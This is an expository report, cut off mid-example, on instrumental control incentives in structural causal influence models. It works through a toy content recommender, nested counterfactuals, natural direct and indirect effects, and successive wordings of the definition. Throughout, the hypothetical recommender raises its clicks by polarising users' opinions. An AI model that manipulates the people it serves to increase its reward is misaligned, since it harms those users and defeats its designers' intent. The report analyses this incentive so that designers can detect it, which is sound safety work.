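# Instrumental control incentives: a decision's effect on utility through a given variable

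## Decision problems written as causal models

In the causal analysis of decision-making, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, loosely speaking, when its decision affects its expected utility through that variable. These are the variables the agent influences in order to get what it wants. The agent can be any human or artificial system that chooses among options to score well on some measure of utility. For example, a chess player often has an instrumental control incentive on the opponent's queen, since taking the queen helps to win the game.

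The chess example comes from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the concept as a "control incentive". *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed it "instrumental control incentive". Such an analysis is appealing partly because it predicts behaviour, imperfectly, without any knowledge of how the agent works inside. One only has to assume that the agent is capable enough to find what serves its goal, but one also has to describe its surroundings carefully. For example, a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, but that altitude is different for an aeroplane and a helicopter.

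The description also has to be causal. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with smoking in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*. A smoker can't tell from a correlation between smoking and lung cancer whether quitting would change her risk, because something else might cause both. If she believes that smoking causes cancer, she has reason to expect that her choice affects her risk. Any agent that weighs its options likewise needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, which it can't learn from correlations alone.

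### Variables, functions and random inputs

A structural causal model, a formalism set out by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of a set of variables and a structural function for computing each one. The function takes the variable's direct causes and one random input that belongs to that variable alone, and returns a value. The random inputs are independent of one another and stand for whatever the modeller left out. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly. For example, if a user's opinion depends on the posts she reads, the posts cannot also depend on that same opinion.

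Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a content recommender, a system that picks posts for a user and is scored on her clicks. Its designers are happy for it to match posts to her interests, but they do not want it to show her polarising material to make her clicks more predictable. Carey and colleagues connect this example to a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system learning from reward can raise its score by changing the user.

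A stripped-down version of the recommender needs three variables. D is the choice of posts, 0 for neutral and 1 for polarising. O is the user's opinion after reading them, 0 for moderate and 1 for polarised. U is the number of clicks. The functions are

O = D

U = 5 + 4·O − D

The numbers are illustrative. The user adopts the slant of the posts she sees. She starts from five clicks, and a polarised opinion adds four. Polarising posts reduce the total by one because, opinion aside, she likes them slightly less. Posts therefore affect clicks both directly and through her opinion.

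For the moment, let a coin decide D. The coin is then the random input of D, while the functions for O and U ignore theirs. Once the coin has landed, everything else follows: tails gives neutral posts, a moderate opinion and 5 clicks, and heads gives polarising posts, a polarised opinion and 8 clicks. Every structural causal model works this way. If ε stands for a complete setting of the random inputs, then ε determines the value of each variable, and one finds the value by working through the functions from causes to effects. All the uncertainty sits in ε. The probability that a variable W has the value w is the total probability of the settings that produce it:

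Pr(W = w) = the sum of P(ε) over every ε for which W(ε) = w

Requiring a deterministic function, even for a person's opinion, does not restrict the probabilities a model can represent, as the statistician Philip Dawid explains in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024). Given any rule for the probabilities of Y at each value x of its cause, we can draw a number e at random between 0 and 1 and set Y to the value that lies a fraction e of the way up the distribution for x. Y is then a function of x and e, and it has the probabilities the rule prescribed. For instance, if polarising posts sway three users in four, we can set O = 1 whenever the posts are polarising and e exceeds ¼. Dawid adds that many different functions would reproduce the same probabilities.

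### Setting a variable, and the potential response

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the model. Formally, do(X = x) replaces the structural function of X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and all the random inputs unchanged. Only X and the variables downstream of it can change as a result.

Setting a variable is therefore different from observing it. Suppose the coin still determines the posts. Someone who observes that a user's opinion is polarised can infer that the coin came up heads, because nothing else in this model polarises anyone. If a persuasive friend instead sets the user's opinion to 1 directly, the opinion carries no information about the coin, and the posts do not change.

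Real actions seldom affect only one variable directly. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether one could intervene on a person's sense of being wealthy by giving him a large sum of stolen money and telling him that it is stolen. If he doesn't care where wealth comes from, the gift directly affects only his wealth, and any change in his happiness follows from that. If he does care, as most people would, the gift also affects his happiness directly, so it doesn't count as an intervention on wealth. One must therefore already know a fair amount about causes to recognise an intervention.

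The notation for the result of an intervention on the decision is a subscript. X_d, the potential response of X to d, is the value X would take if the decision were set to d with all random inputs unchanged. In the recommender:

O_0 = 0 and U_0 = 5 + 4·0 − 0 = 5

O_1 = 1 and U_1 = 5 + 4·1 − 1 = 8

The clause about unchanged random inputs has no effect in this example, because O and U don't depend on their random inputs. It matters when users differ. Suppose S = 1 for users whose views are settled and S = 0 for everyone else, a quarter of users are settled, and the opinion function is now O = D·(1 − S), so that posts move only the unsettled. Then O_1 is 1 for an unsettled user and 0 for a settled user, whose clicks under polarising posts are U_1 = 5 + 0 − 1 = 4. Keeping the random inputs fixed means comparing the same user under different posts. Averaging over all users would instead give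 U_1 = 7, which is not the value for any individual user.

The smoking decision has the same structure. Heckerman and Shachter list four possible states for a smoker: she gets cancer only if she continues, she never gets it, she gets it whatever she does, or she gets it only if she quits, which is strange but conceivable. Each state is a complete list of potential responses because it gives an outcome for both continuing and quitting. Heckerman and Shachter count the decision as a cause of the cancer if she believes the two outcomes differ in at least one possible state. Like the user with her posts, she can never check which state she is in, because she will either quit or continue and so will see only one of the two outcomes.

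### Replacing the coin with an agent

In a decision problem, the modeller knows how the world responds to D, but the agent, not a coin, chooses the value of D. A structural causal influence model represents this by giving the decision variable no function. It also marks some of the other variables as utilities, which are numbers whose sum the agent tries to make large and which affect nothing else in the model. Every variable that is neither a decision nor a utility, such as the user's opinion, keeps its ordinary structural function.

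A diagram of the model has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses. The values of all the variables it sees make up the decision context. A policy is a rule that maps decision contexts to decisions. It may also use the random input of D, which allows the agent to randomize.

A policy has the same form as a structural function. It takes the variables with arrows into D, plus a random input, and returns a value of D. Using the policy as D's structural function therefore turns the decision problem into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every variable has a structural function. The probability that the user ends up polarised is undefined until the policy is added, after which that probability and every potential response have values.

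Potential responses to a decision are defined even if the policy never takes it. Suppose the recommender always polarises, so that D = 1, O = 1 and U = 8. The intervention do(D = 0) still overrides the policy, just as it would override a coin flip, and U_0 is still 5. An instrumental control incentive depends on comparing what actually happens under the policy with what would happen under an intervention on D.

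### Optimal policies

An optimal policy is one that maximises expected total utility. The three-variable recommender observes nothing, so it has a single, empty decision context, and all that a policy can settle is the probability p of showing polarising posts. Expected clicks are

(1 − p)·5 + p·8 = 5 + 3p

which is largest at p = 1. Always polarising is optimal, and it is the only optimal policy. Nobody told the recommender to polarise people. Polarising posts even cost a click when one leaves opinion out of account, and they win by three only because they also change what the user thinks.

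The optimal policy depends on the numbers as well as the arrows. If we replace the 4 in the click function with another number k, polarising posts yield 4 + k clicks and neutral posts yield 5. The recommender then shows polarising posts when k is above 1 and neutral posts when k is below 1, although the diagram is the same. At k = 1 the two choices tie and every policy is optimal. Because such ties can occur, when we define what an agent has an incentive to do, we must specify whether the definition refers to one optimal policy or all of them.

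Observations give a policy more to do. Go back to the version in which a quarter of users have settled views, and let the recommender see S before it picks the posts. There are now two decision contexts, and four policies that don't randomise:

| Policy | Clicks from an unsettled user (¾ of users) | Clicks from a settled user (¼ of users) | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never polarise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
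| Always polarise | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Polarise only unsettled users | 8 | 5 | 7.25 |
| Polarise only settled users | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |

The best policy shows polarising posts only to users whose opinions they can change. Without the arrow from S to D, this policy is unavailable, and the best the recommender can do is show them to everybody, which yields 7. The context now also determines whether the decision affects utility through opinion, which it does only when the user is unsettled.

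Assuming that the agent is optimal is a strong idealisation. A recommender that stopped training too early, or never happened to try polarising posts, might show neutral ones forever. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the agent's architecture and relies on the agent being good enough at attaining utility. The analysis describes the decision problem that the designers have posed, and a weak agent may fail to act on the incentives in that problem. The analysis is still useful to designers because it identifies trouble that better training would make worse.

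Models with a single decision can still represent several kinds of problem. Everitt and colleagues note that they cover supervised learning, where a system makes a prediction and gets a score for its accuracy, and bandit problems, where it picks one option and collects a reward. They also cover a long sequence of moves if one treats the choice of the whole strategy as the decision.

### Where the model comes from

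Structural causal influence models derive from Pearl's causal models and the influence diagrams of decision analysis. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when a single drawing replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of an earlier paper, attributes the appeal of these diagrams to the fact that computers could process them and people without technical training could still read them. However, the arrows in an influence diagram do not necessarily represent causes. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter argued that the ordinary diagram was inadequate for causal reasoning and proposed a stricter "canonical form", in which deterministic functions govern whatever responds to the decision. In 2002 Dawid described a functional influence diagram, which used structural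 functions where earlier diagrams had conditional probabilities. Carey and colleagues combined these ideas in 2020. They added utilities to Dawid's functional version, required a function for every variable except the decision, and named the result a structural causal influence model.

Dawid is lukewarm about functional models. For predicting the average effect of an intervention, he argues, the functions and their random inputs add nothing to a causal model that uses only probabilities. The functions are needed for questions about what would have happened in a particular case, because a potential response is the output of a function at a fixed random input, and a model with only probabilities has no such function. But different sets of functions can imply the same probabilities and still give different answers about the particular case, and data cannot distinguish between them. The definition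 of an instrumental control incentive requires a functional model because it uses potential responses, with one nested inside another.

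## Nested counterfactuals and effects along chosen paths

Polarising posts get the three-variable recommender three more clicks than neutral ones. They lose one click directly and gain four through the user's opinion. To measure the effect through her opinion, we have to let the opinion respond to a different decision while keeping the posts the same. The intervention do(D = 0) can't do that because it changes both the posts and the opinion.

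A nested counterfactual can describe a decision's effect on utility through a given variable X. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value it would have under decision d, while the decision itself keeps its actual value. The counterfactual is nested because the value given to X is itself a potential response.

### Computing U_{X_d}

Take one setting ε of the random inputs. The calculation then has three steps.

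1. Let the policy choose, and write down the actual decision.
2. Go back to the start with the same ε, set the decision to d instead, and compute X. Call the result x.
3. Return to the actual decision, set X to x, and compute utility.

Everitt and colleagues write this in one line:

U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε)

In the recommender, the actual decision is D = 1. Under neutral posts the opinion would be O_0 = 0. Combining that opinion with the polarising posts gives

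U_{O_0} = 5 + 4·0 − 1 = 4

against the actual U = 8. The recommender would therefore lose four clicks if its posts stayed the same but left her opinion alone. This is also one click less than U_0 = 5, because she is still reading posts that she likes slightly less.

The user in this calculation reads polarising posts but stays moderate, even though everyone in the model who reads such posts becomes polarised. The calculation is still possible because it only requires the click function to have a value for that combination, which it does.

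Carey and colleagues explain the idea with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision can affect test results directly and also through attendance. If the lecture stays offline, the nested counterfactual is the test result of students who can't watch online but attend only as often as they would if the lecture were online.

Step 2 gives X a value that the decision could have produced. For example, no post can change the opinions of users with settled views. If the actual posts shown to one of these users are neutral, her opinion under polarising posts would still be moderate, so O_1 = 0 and U_{O_1} = 5. Simply setting her opinion to 1 would give 9 clicks, but the recommender cannot bring that about.

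The calculation also has to follow the same user through all three steps. Suppose that posts polarise only unsettled users, as before, but that a polarised opinion adds clicks only for settled users:

O = D·(1 − S) and U = 5 + 4·O·S − D

If the actual posts are neutral, U_{O_1} is 5 for every user, because the unsettled users would change their minds but wouldn't click more, and the settled users wouldn't change their minds. Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer, 5 + 4·¾·¼ = 5.75. It combines the three in four users whom polarising posts sway with the one in four who clicks more when polarised, but no user is in both groups.

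### Total, direct and indirect effects

Quantities of this kind come from epidemiology, where researchers wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, give the example of a trial in which smokers quit and then have less hypertension and fewer heart attacks. We want to know how much of the fall in heart attacks does not depend on the fall in hypertension. Intuitively, this is the effect of quitting with hypertension unchanged, but "unchanged" could mean several things.

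Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, defined the pure direct effect, in which each person's hypertension stays at whatever it would have been had she kept smoking. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, adopted the definition, renamed it the natural direct effect and added a natural indirect effect.

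To write these down, let U_{d,o} be the number of clicks if we set the posts to d and the opinion to o. We can then take the opinion from one decision and the posts from another: U_{1,O_0} is the number of clicks with polarising posts and the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. For a change from neutral to polarising posts, with E standing for the average over the random inputs, the effects are:

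Total effect = E[U_1 − U_0] = 8 − 5 = 3

Controlled direct effect = E[U_{1,o} − U_{0,o}] = −1, whether o is 0 or 1

Natural direct effect = E[U_{1,O_0} − U_0] = 4 − 5 = −1

Natural indirect effect = E[U_{0,O_1} − U_0] = 9 − 5 = 4

The total effect of changing the posts includes the response of every variable they affect. The controlled direct effect changes the posts while holding the opinion at one chosen value for all users. The natural direct effect changes the posts but leaves each user with the opinion she would have had under neutral ones. The natural indirect effect keeps the posts neutral but gives each user the opinion she would have had under polarising ones.

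Here the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. A well-known medical case, which Pearl takes from Hesslow, has the same pattern. Doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevented pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect could therefore be small even if its direct effect were substantial.

In the recommender, the controlled and natural direct effects are both −1, because posts reduce clicks by one whatever the user's opinion. But the two effects can differ, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient doesn't recover if we give him the drug but leave his aspirin at the untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero, because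 a patient on aspirin benefits from the drug.

"Unchanged" can also mean considering only people whose mediator would be the same either way. In the version with settled users, these are the settled users, and polarising posts reduce each one's clicks by one. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that this approach cannot be used when the treatment changes everyone's mediator, as it does in the three-variable recommender. It also cannot measure the effect that goes through opinion, because it leaves out the users whose opinions change.

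Holding the opinion constant isolates the direct effect of posts on clicks. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold constant. A nested counterfactual isolates the indirect effect by computing clicks from the old posts and the opinion that the new posts would produce.

Pearl argues that many practical questions concern quantities that no setting of the variables can produce. Suppose the drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting everyone's headache to zero would be the wrong calculation, because people also get headaches for other reasons. The manufacturer wants to cut one causal connection and leave the rest alone, so it needs the natural direct effect. A firm needs the same effect when deciding whether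 to hide a decision from a competitor, and the natural indirect effect when deciding whether to bluff the competitor into believing that it has made the decision.

The distinction also matters for discrimination in hiring. In 1996 a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl treats this as a question about the natural direct effect. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) compares two ways of narrowing a gender gap in hiring. Making the hiring decision blind to gender removes the direct effect, and equalising qualifications removes the indirect effect. A policymaker would want to know in advance which would narrow the gap more.

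### Why the reference decision matters

In the recommender, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, −1 + 4 = 3, but this isn't true in general. If aspirin alone does nothing for Pearl's patient, the drug has neither a natural direct effect nor a natural indirect effect on him, even though it cures him.

The same thing can happen with clicks. Keep O = D, but let the click function be

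U = 5 + 3·D·O

so that the user clicks more only if the posts are polarising and she is polarised too. From neutral to polarising posts:

Total effect = (5 + 3·1·1) − (5 + 3·0·0) = 3

Natural direct effect = (5 + 3·1·0) − 5 = 0

Natural indirect effect = (5 + 3·0·1) − 5 = 0

Starting from neutral posts, changing only the posts or only the opinion gains nothing. Now start from polarising posts and let only the opinion return to what it would be under neutral ones. The indirect effect is U_{1,O_0} − U_1 = 5 − 8 = −3. The direct effect in this direction is also −3, because the extra clicks require both polarising posts and the opinion they produce. The two effects add up to −6, although the total loss is only 3.

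The pattern reverses if polarising posts and a polarised user are each enough to raise clicks. Let the click function be U = 5 + 3·max(D, O), so that either one adds three clicks and both together also add three. Starting from neutral posts, the direct and indirect effects are then 3 each. Starting from polarising posts, both effects are 0, because removing one factor leaves the other, which still adds the three clicks.

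| Clicks (with O = D) | Change in posts | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4·O − D | neutral to polarising | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 5 + 4·O − D | polarising to neutral | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| 5 + 3·D·O | neutral to polarising | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 + 3·D·O | polarising to neutral | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 5 + 3·max(D, O) | neutral to polarising | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 + 3·max(D, O) | polarising to neutral | −3 | 0 | 0 |

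Pearl proves a relationship that holds in every row. The total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. To see why, add and subtract U_{1,O_0}:

U_1 − U_0 = (U_{1,O_0} − U_0) + (U_1 − U_{1,O_0})

The bracket containing U_0 is the direct effect of going from neutral to polarising. The other bracket is minus the indirect effect of going from polarising to neutral. With U = 5 + 3·D·O, the total effect is 3 = 0 − (−3). In a linear model, reversing a change just reverses the signs of its effects, so the direct and indirect effects of the same change sum to the total effect.

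Robins and Greenland called the difference U_1 − U_{1,O_0} the total indirect effect. It and the pure direct effect always sum to the total effect, and some later authors define the natural indirect effect this way. Pearl objects that a quantity defined as the remainder after the direct effect is redundant, and that it describes a change in a different direction from the other effects, which makes comparison difficult. In his terms, it measures how much of the response is "owed to" mediation, whereas the natural indirect effect measures how much is "explained by" it. In the example with U = 5 + 3·D·O, all three added clicks are owed to the change in opinion, but that change alone explains none of them.

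The natural reference for an agent's incentives is the decision the agent actually makes. With U = 5 + 3·D·O, the best choice is still to polarise, since it yields 8 clicks rather than 5. An analyst who took neutral posts as the reference would find no effect through opinion and might conclude that this recommender has no use for polarised users, even though it would lose all three extra clicks without them. Starting from the actual decision reveals the effect, because U is 8 and U_{O_0} is 5. Everitt and colleagues therefore identify an instrumental control incentive with a natural indirect effect in the model that results when the agent follows an optimal policy.

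Starting from the actual decision can also give a zero effect that seems wrong. With U = 5 + 3·max(D, O), the recommender polarises its users, and a polarised user would click more on any posts, yet U_{O_0} = U = 8. I think most people's intuitions are divided here, but the zero correctly describes what the recommender relies on, because the polarising posts would attract the same three extra clicks from a moderate user. The result could change if the recommender were redesigned. If the designers stopped counting the clicks that polarising posts attract directly, the function would become U = 5 + 3·O, and all three extra clicks would then depend on the user's opinion.

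### Effects along any set of paths

So far there has been only one route through opinion. Suppose that users can also join partisan groups, and let G be the number of groups a user joins. She joins one if she is polarised and one if the posts advertise it, which only polarising posts do. Each group brings two more clicks:

O = D

G = O + D

U = 5 + 4·O − D + 2·G

Polarising posts now yield 5 + 4 − 1 + 4 = 12 clicks and neutral posts still yield 5. The total effect of 7 travels along four paths:

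| Path | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| posts → clicks | −1 |
| posts → opinion → clicks | 4 |
| posts → groups → clicks | 2 |
| posts → opinion → groups → clicks | 2 |

How would we isolate the effect along posts → opinion → groups → clicks? Holding the opinion constant would block it, and so would holding the groups constant. Pearl instead controls which inputs each function receives. Choose a set g of arrows, a reference decision d* and a new decision d. For each variable, split its direct causes into those whose arrows belong to g and those whose arrows don't. Then replace its function f with

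f*(causes in g, random input) = f(causes in g, other causes at their values under d*, random input)

The effect of d on utility along g is the total effect of changing the decision from d* to d in this modified model. The random inputs stay the same throughout.

To compute the effect of switching from neutral to polarising posts along the path through opinion and groups, we give the opinion function the new posts, so O = 1. The group function receives the new opinion but the old posts, so G = 1 + 0 = 1. The click function receives the new number of groups but the old opinion and posts, so U = 5 + 0 − 0 + 2 = 7. Neutral posts gave U = 5, so the effect along this path is 2. In this calculation, the user joins a group as a polarised person but otherwise clicks as a moderate one. Nobody could arrange this in practice, but we can still compute U because each function has a value for the inputs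 it gets.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) addresses the separate question of when experiments can estimate such an effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these effects to train agents.

The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} is a special case of Pearl's construction. Let g contain every arrow on any path from D to U through X, let the reference be the actual decision, and let d be the new one. The variables that carry the decision's influence to X then receive the inputs they would have under d, so X takes the value X_d. Downstream of X, each function receives the changed values of X and the variables it affects, while its other inputs keep their actual values. This is step 3 of the procedure, so the effect along g is U_{X_d} − U.

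In the model with groups, the actual decision is to polarise, and U = 12. To find U_{O_0}, we set the opinion to 0 and recompute the number of groups. The posts still advertise one, so G = 0 + 1 = 1 and

U_{O_0} = 5 + 4·0 − 1 + 2·1 = 6

The loss of 6 clicks consists of 4 along posts → opinion → clicks and 2 along posts → opinion → groups → clicks. G has to fall from 2 to 1 because one of those groups was a result of her opinion. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) likewise describes the natural indirect effect as covering all the paths through a mediator, and it uses further nesting to select only some of them. Here U_{G_{O_0}} lets the opinion affect clicks only through group membership. Its value is 5 + 4·1 − 1 + 2·1 = 10, 2 below the actual 12.

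We can do the same calculation for the groups. Under neutral posts the user would join none, so U_{G_0} = 5 + 4 − 1 + 0 = 8, a loss of 4. The losses for opinion and groups add up to 10 clicks, 3 more than the recommender gains by polarising. The direct effect of −1 accounts for 1 click of the difference. The other 2 come from the path posts → opinion → groups → clicks, which is counted twice because it goes through both variables. U_{X_d} can therefore measure how much utility depends on the decision's influence on one variable, but even in a linear model we can't add up these amounts across variables to divide the agent's utility among them.

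## The definition, clause by clause

An instrumental control incentive is defined by comparing U, the actual utility, with U_{X_d}, the utility when X alone responds to a different decision d. Carey and colleagues explain this comparison with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. If she could set any variable by magic, she would want to set attendance whenever some level of it gave better test results. Without magic, she can change attendance only by putting the lecture online or keeping it offline, so she can reach only the levels that one of these decisions would produce. If U_{X_d} differs from U for some decision d, she can gain utility by controlling X, or would lose utility if she lost the control she has.

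Carey and colleagues call this a first approximation. It doesn't specify which policy the agent follows or how to average over the random inputs. The full definition specifies both, and its wording has changed since 2020. This section uses small numerical models to show what each clause contributes. Models without a cited source were worked out for this report.

### Three versions of the wording

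For a policy π and a decision context c, let E_π[U | c] be the average of U over the settings of the random inputs that lead to c, when the agent follows π. In 2020 Carey and colleagues defined what they then called a control incentive. There is one on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there exist a decision context c of positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c]

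In the three-variable recommender, with O = D and U = 5 + 4·O − D, the only context is the empty one, and the only optimal policy is to polarise. If d = 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so there is a control incentive on the user's opinion. The definition requires the context to have positive probability because an average over a context that never arises is undefined, and an optimal policy can prescribe anything there without changing expected utility.

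Under Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* (2021), there is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context c if the same inequality holds for all optimal policies. Tying the incentive to a context makes the definition more informative. For example, the recommender that sees whether a user's views are settled would get 4 clicks instead of 8 from an unsettled user if her opinion stayed moderate, but no post can change a settled user's opinion. The 2021 wording therefore gives a control incentive on opinion only when the user is unsettled, while the 2020 wording gives one without distinguishing the two cases.

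The 2021 definition also no longer includes the words "there exists an alternative decision". The inequality still contains d, but the definition doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for some d, for every d, or for a d chosen beforehand.

A revision of the 2020 paper followed in June 2025. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey's 2024 doctoral thesis at Oxford, includes an earlier draft of the revision. In that draft, the incentive is on a set of variables instead of a single one, and d is still unspecified.

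| | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 draft of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | control incentive | instrumental control incentive | instrumental control incentive |
| Incentive on | one variable | one variable | a set of variables |
| Decision context | some context, possibly a different one for each optimal policy | a given context | a given context |
| Alternative decision d | some d, possibly a different one for each optimal policy | unspecified | unspecified |

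### Which alternative decision?

The definition can't require the inequality to hold for every d, because one possible d is the decision the agent takes anyway. For that d, X_d is the same as X, and the two sides are equal. An agent can always be optimal without randomising, by picking one best decision in each context. Under such a policy the inequality fails for one d in every context, so no variable in any model would have an incentive.

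Two readings remain, which we can call policy-first and decision-first. On the policy-first reading, each optimal policy has some d that makes the two sides differ, and different policies may need different values of d. The decision-first reading is more demanding because a single d has to make the two sides differ under all optimal policies.

The readings can disagree. Suppose a user clicks only on posts she agrees with, but takes her opinions from the posts:

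O = D

U = 1 if O = D, and 0 otherwise

Her opinion always matches the posts, so both decisions yield one click and every policy is optimal. The averages are:

| Optimal policy | Actual clicks | Clicks with the opinion from neutral posts, U_{O_0} | Clicks with the opinion from polarising posts, U_{O_1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always polarising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Polarising with probability p | 1 | 1 − p | p |

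Every row contains a number other than 1, so on the policy-first reading there is an incentive on opinion. But d = 0 makes no difference for the recommender that is always neutral, and d = 1 makes no difference for the one that always polarises. No single d makes a difference for every policy, so on the decision-first reading there is no incentive.

The policy-first answer seems right here. Whichever slant the recommender chooses, it gets a click only because the user's opinion follows the posts. If her opinion had responded to posts with the other slant instead, she wouldn't have clicked.

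The click function U = 5 + k·O − D gives another reason to prefer the policy-first reading. When k is above 1, the recommender polarises, and returning only the opinion to moderate would cut its clicks from 4 + k to 4. When k is below 1, it shows neutral posts, and polarising only the opinion would change its clicks from 5 to 5 + k. An incentive therefore exists under both readings for any k other than 0 and 1. At k = 1 the decisions tie. The incentive still exists under the policy-first reading but not under the decision-first reading, because the always-neutral policy requires d = 1 and the always-polarising policy requires d = 0, so no single d works for both. It would be strange if the incentive existed at k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 but not at k = 1, since clicks depend on the user's opinion in much the same way at all three values.

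In the 2020 text, Carey and colleagues write the definition both in words and in symbols, and both versions put the optimal policy before d. A footnote restates it in terms of mediation: under all optimal policies, some alternative decision has a nonzero average natural indirect effect through X. Carey also describes the incentive as a natural indirect effect that exists for all optimal policies, which fits the same reading, though he doesn't mention d there. The words missing in 2021 look like an abbreviation rather than a change of mind, so in what follows "some d" may depend on the policy.

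The choice of reading makes no difference in many models, including those with only one optimal policy and those where the decision affects utility only through X. In the second case, U_{X_d} is the same as U_d, so an incentive exists in a context exactly when at least one decision is worse there than the best one. That worse decision serves as d for every optimal policy. The readings can disagree only if some decisions tie for best and the decision also affects utility by a route that avoids X.

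### Why every optimal policy has to agree

Ties matter in another way, because an agent with several optimal policies may rely on X under some of them and not under others. Keep O = D and let the click function be

U = 5 + D·O − D

Polarising posts get one fewer click, but a polarised user gives them one extra click, which cancels the loss. Neutral posts yield 5 clicks and polarising posts yield 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, so every policy is optimal again. When the recommender shows polarising posts, its utility depends on the user's opinion, because utility would fall to U_{O_0} = 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 if the user had the opinion that neutral posts produce. When it shows neutral posts, utility would stay at U_{O_1} = 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 even if the user were polarised.

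This model has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy and it fails for the policy of always showing neutral posts. If the recommender polarises with any probability p above zero, the average of U_{O_0} is 5 − p rather than 5, but the agent can do just as well without relying on the user's opinion.

In the model where users click on posts they agree with, every policy was also optimal, but each one relied on the opinion. Under the definition, a tie therefore rules out an incentive only if at least one of the tied policies doesn't rely on X.

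If we replace D·O with k·D·O, polarising posts yield 4 + k clicks. When k is above 1, polarising is the only optimal policy and the incentive appears. When k is below 1, showing neutral posts is the only optimal policy and there is no incentive, even though clicks would depend on the user's opinion if the recommender polarised by mistake.

The definition requires all optimal policies to agree, which makes the presence of an incentive a strong claim. If an incentive is present, knowing that an agent is optimal is enough to conclude that its utility is sensitive to its influence through X. The absence of an incentive is a weaker claim. At k = 1, training could still produce an optimal recommender that polarises its users and depends on having done so. To exclude that outcome, a designer has to check whether any optimal policy relies on X.

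### Choosing the context before the policy

The 2020 definition allows the inequality to hold in a different decision context for each optimal policy. The 2021 wording fixes the context first and requires the inequality to hold there for every optimal policy. This change in order does not matter here, although it resembles the difference between the two readings of d.

Suppose the recommender sees whether it is morning or evening, and the click function is U = 5 + D·O − D at both times. A policy that polarises only in the morning and one that polarises only in the evening are both optimal. Each policy relies on the user's opinion at the time of day when it polarises. If these were the only optimal policies, the inequality would hold in some context for each policy, but there would be no context in which it held for both.

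The morning polariser and the evening polariser can't be the only optimal policies, however. We can build another that shows neutral posts in the morning, as the evening polariser does, and in the evening, as the morning polariser does. This policy is also optimal and never relies on the user's opinion, so neither definition finds an incentive.

The same construction works in general. Suppose that no context has an incentive in the 2021 sense. Then for each context c there is an optimal policy under which no d makes a difference in c. Let a combined policy do in each context what the policy for that context does. In a model with one decision, expected utility in a context depends only on what the policy does in that context, so the combined policy is optimal. Under it, no d makes a difference in any context, so there is no control incentive in the 2020 sense either. Conversely, if some context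 has an incentive in the 2021 sense, then under every optimal policy some d makes a difference in that context, which satisfies the 2020 definition. The 2020 definition is thus equivalent to having a 2021 incentive in at least one context of positive probability, provided that d is policy-first in both.

A similar argument doesn't work for the decision-first reading, because two policies that make different decisions in the same context can't be combined this way. In the model where users click on posts they agree with, the recommender could randomise between the two slants, but then both values of d would make a difference instead of neither.

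### A difference in expected utility

The inequality compares averages, so the effects of X on utility can cancel out. Let O = D and

U = 5 + O·Z

where Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the recommender doesn't see it. A polarised opinion makes half of the users click once more and the other half click once less. Both decisions yield 5 clicks on average. If the recommender shows neutral posts, U_{O_1} is 6 for some users and 4 for others, which again averages 5. If it polarises, actual clicks average 5 and U_{O_0} is 5. Each user's clicks depend on her opinion, but there is no incentive on it.

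Comparing average utility is enough even if the agent cares about the spread of its results, because its utility function must reflect that preference. For example, if a recommender prefers a steady 5 clicks to an even chance of 4 or 6, its utility can't simply be the number of clicks, since both options average 5. Its utility function must give the steady 5 a higher average utility.

The incentive appears if the recommender can see Z. When Z = 1, the recommender shows polarising posts and gets 6 clicks, which would fall to 5 if the opinion stayed moderate. When Z = −1, it shows neutral posts and gets 5 clicks, which would fall to 4 if the opinion became polarised. The users are the same as before, and the only difference is that the recommender observes which kind of user it has before choosing posts.

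The two sides of the inequality only have to differ, and the counterfactual utility can be higher than the actual one. Let the click function be

U = 5 + 2·O − 3·D

Polarising posts yield 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 clicks, so the recommender shows neutral posts and gets 5. If the opinion alone responded to polarising posts, it would get

U_{O_1} = 5 + 2·1 − 3·0 = 7

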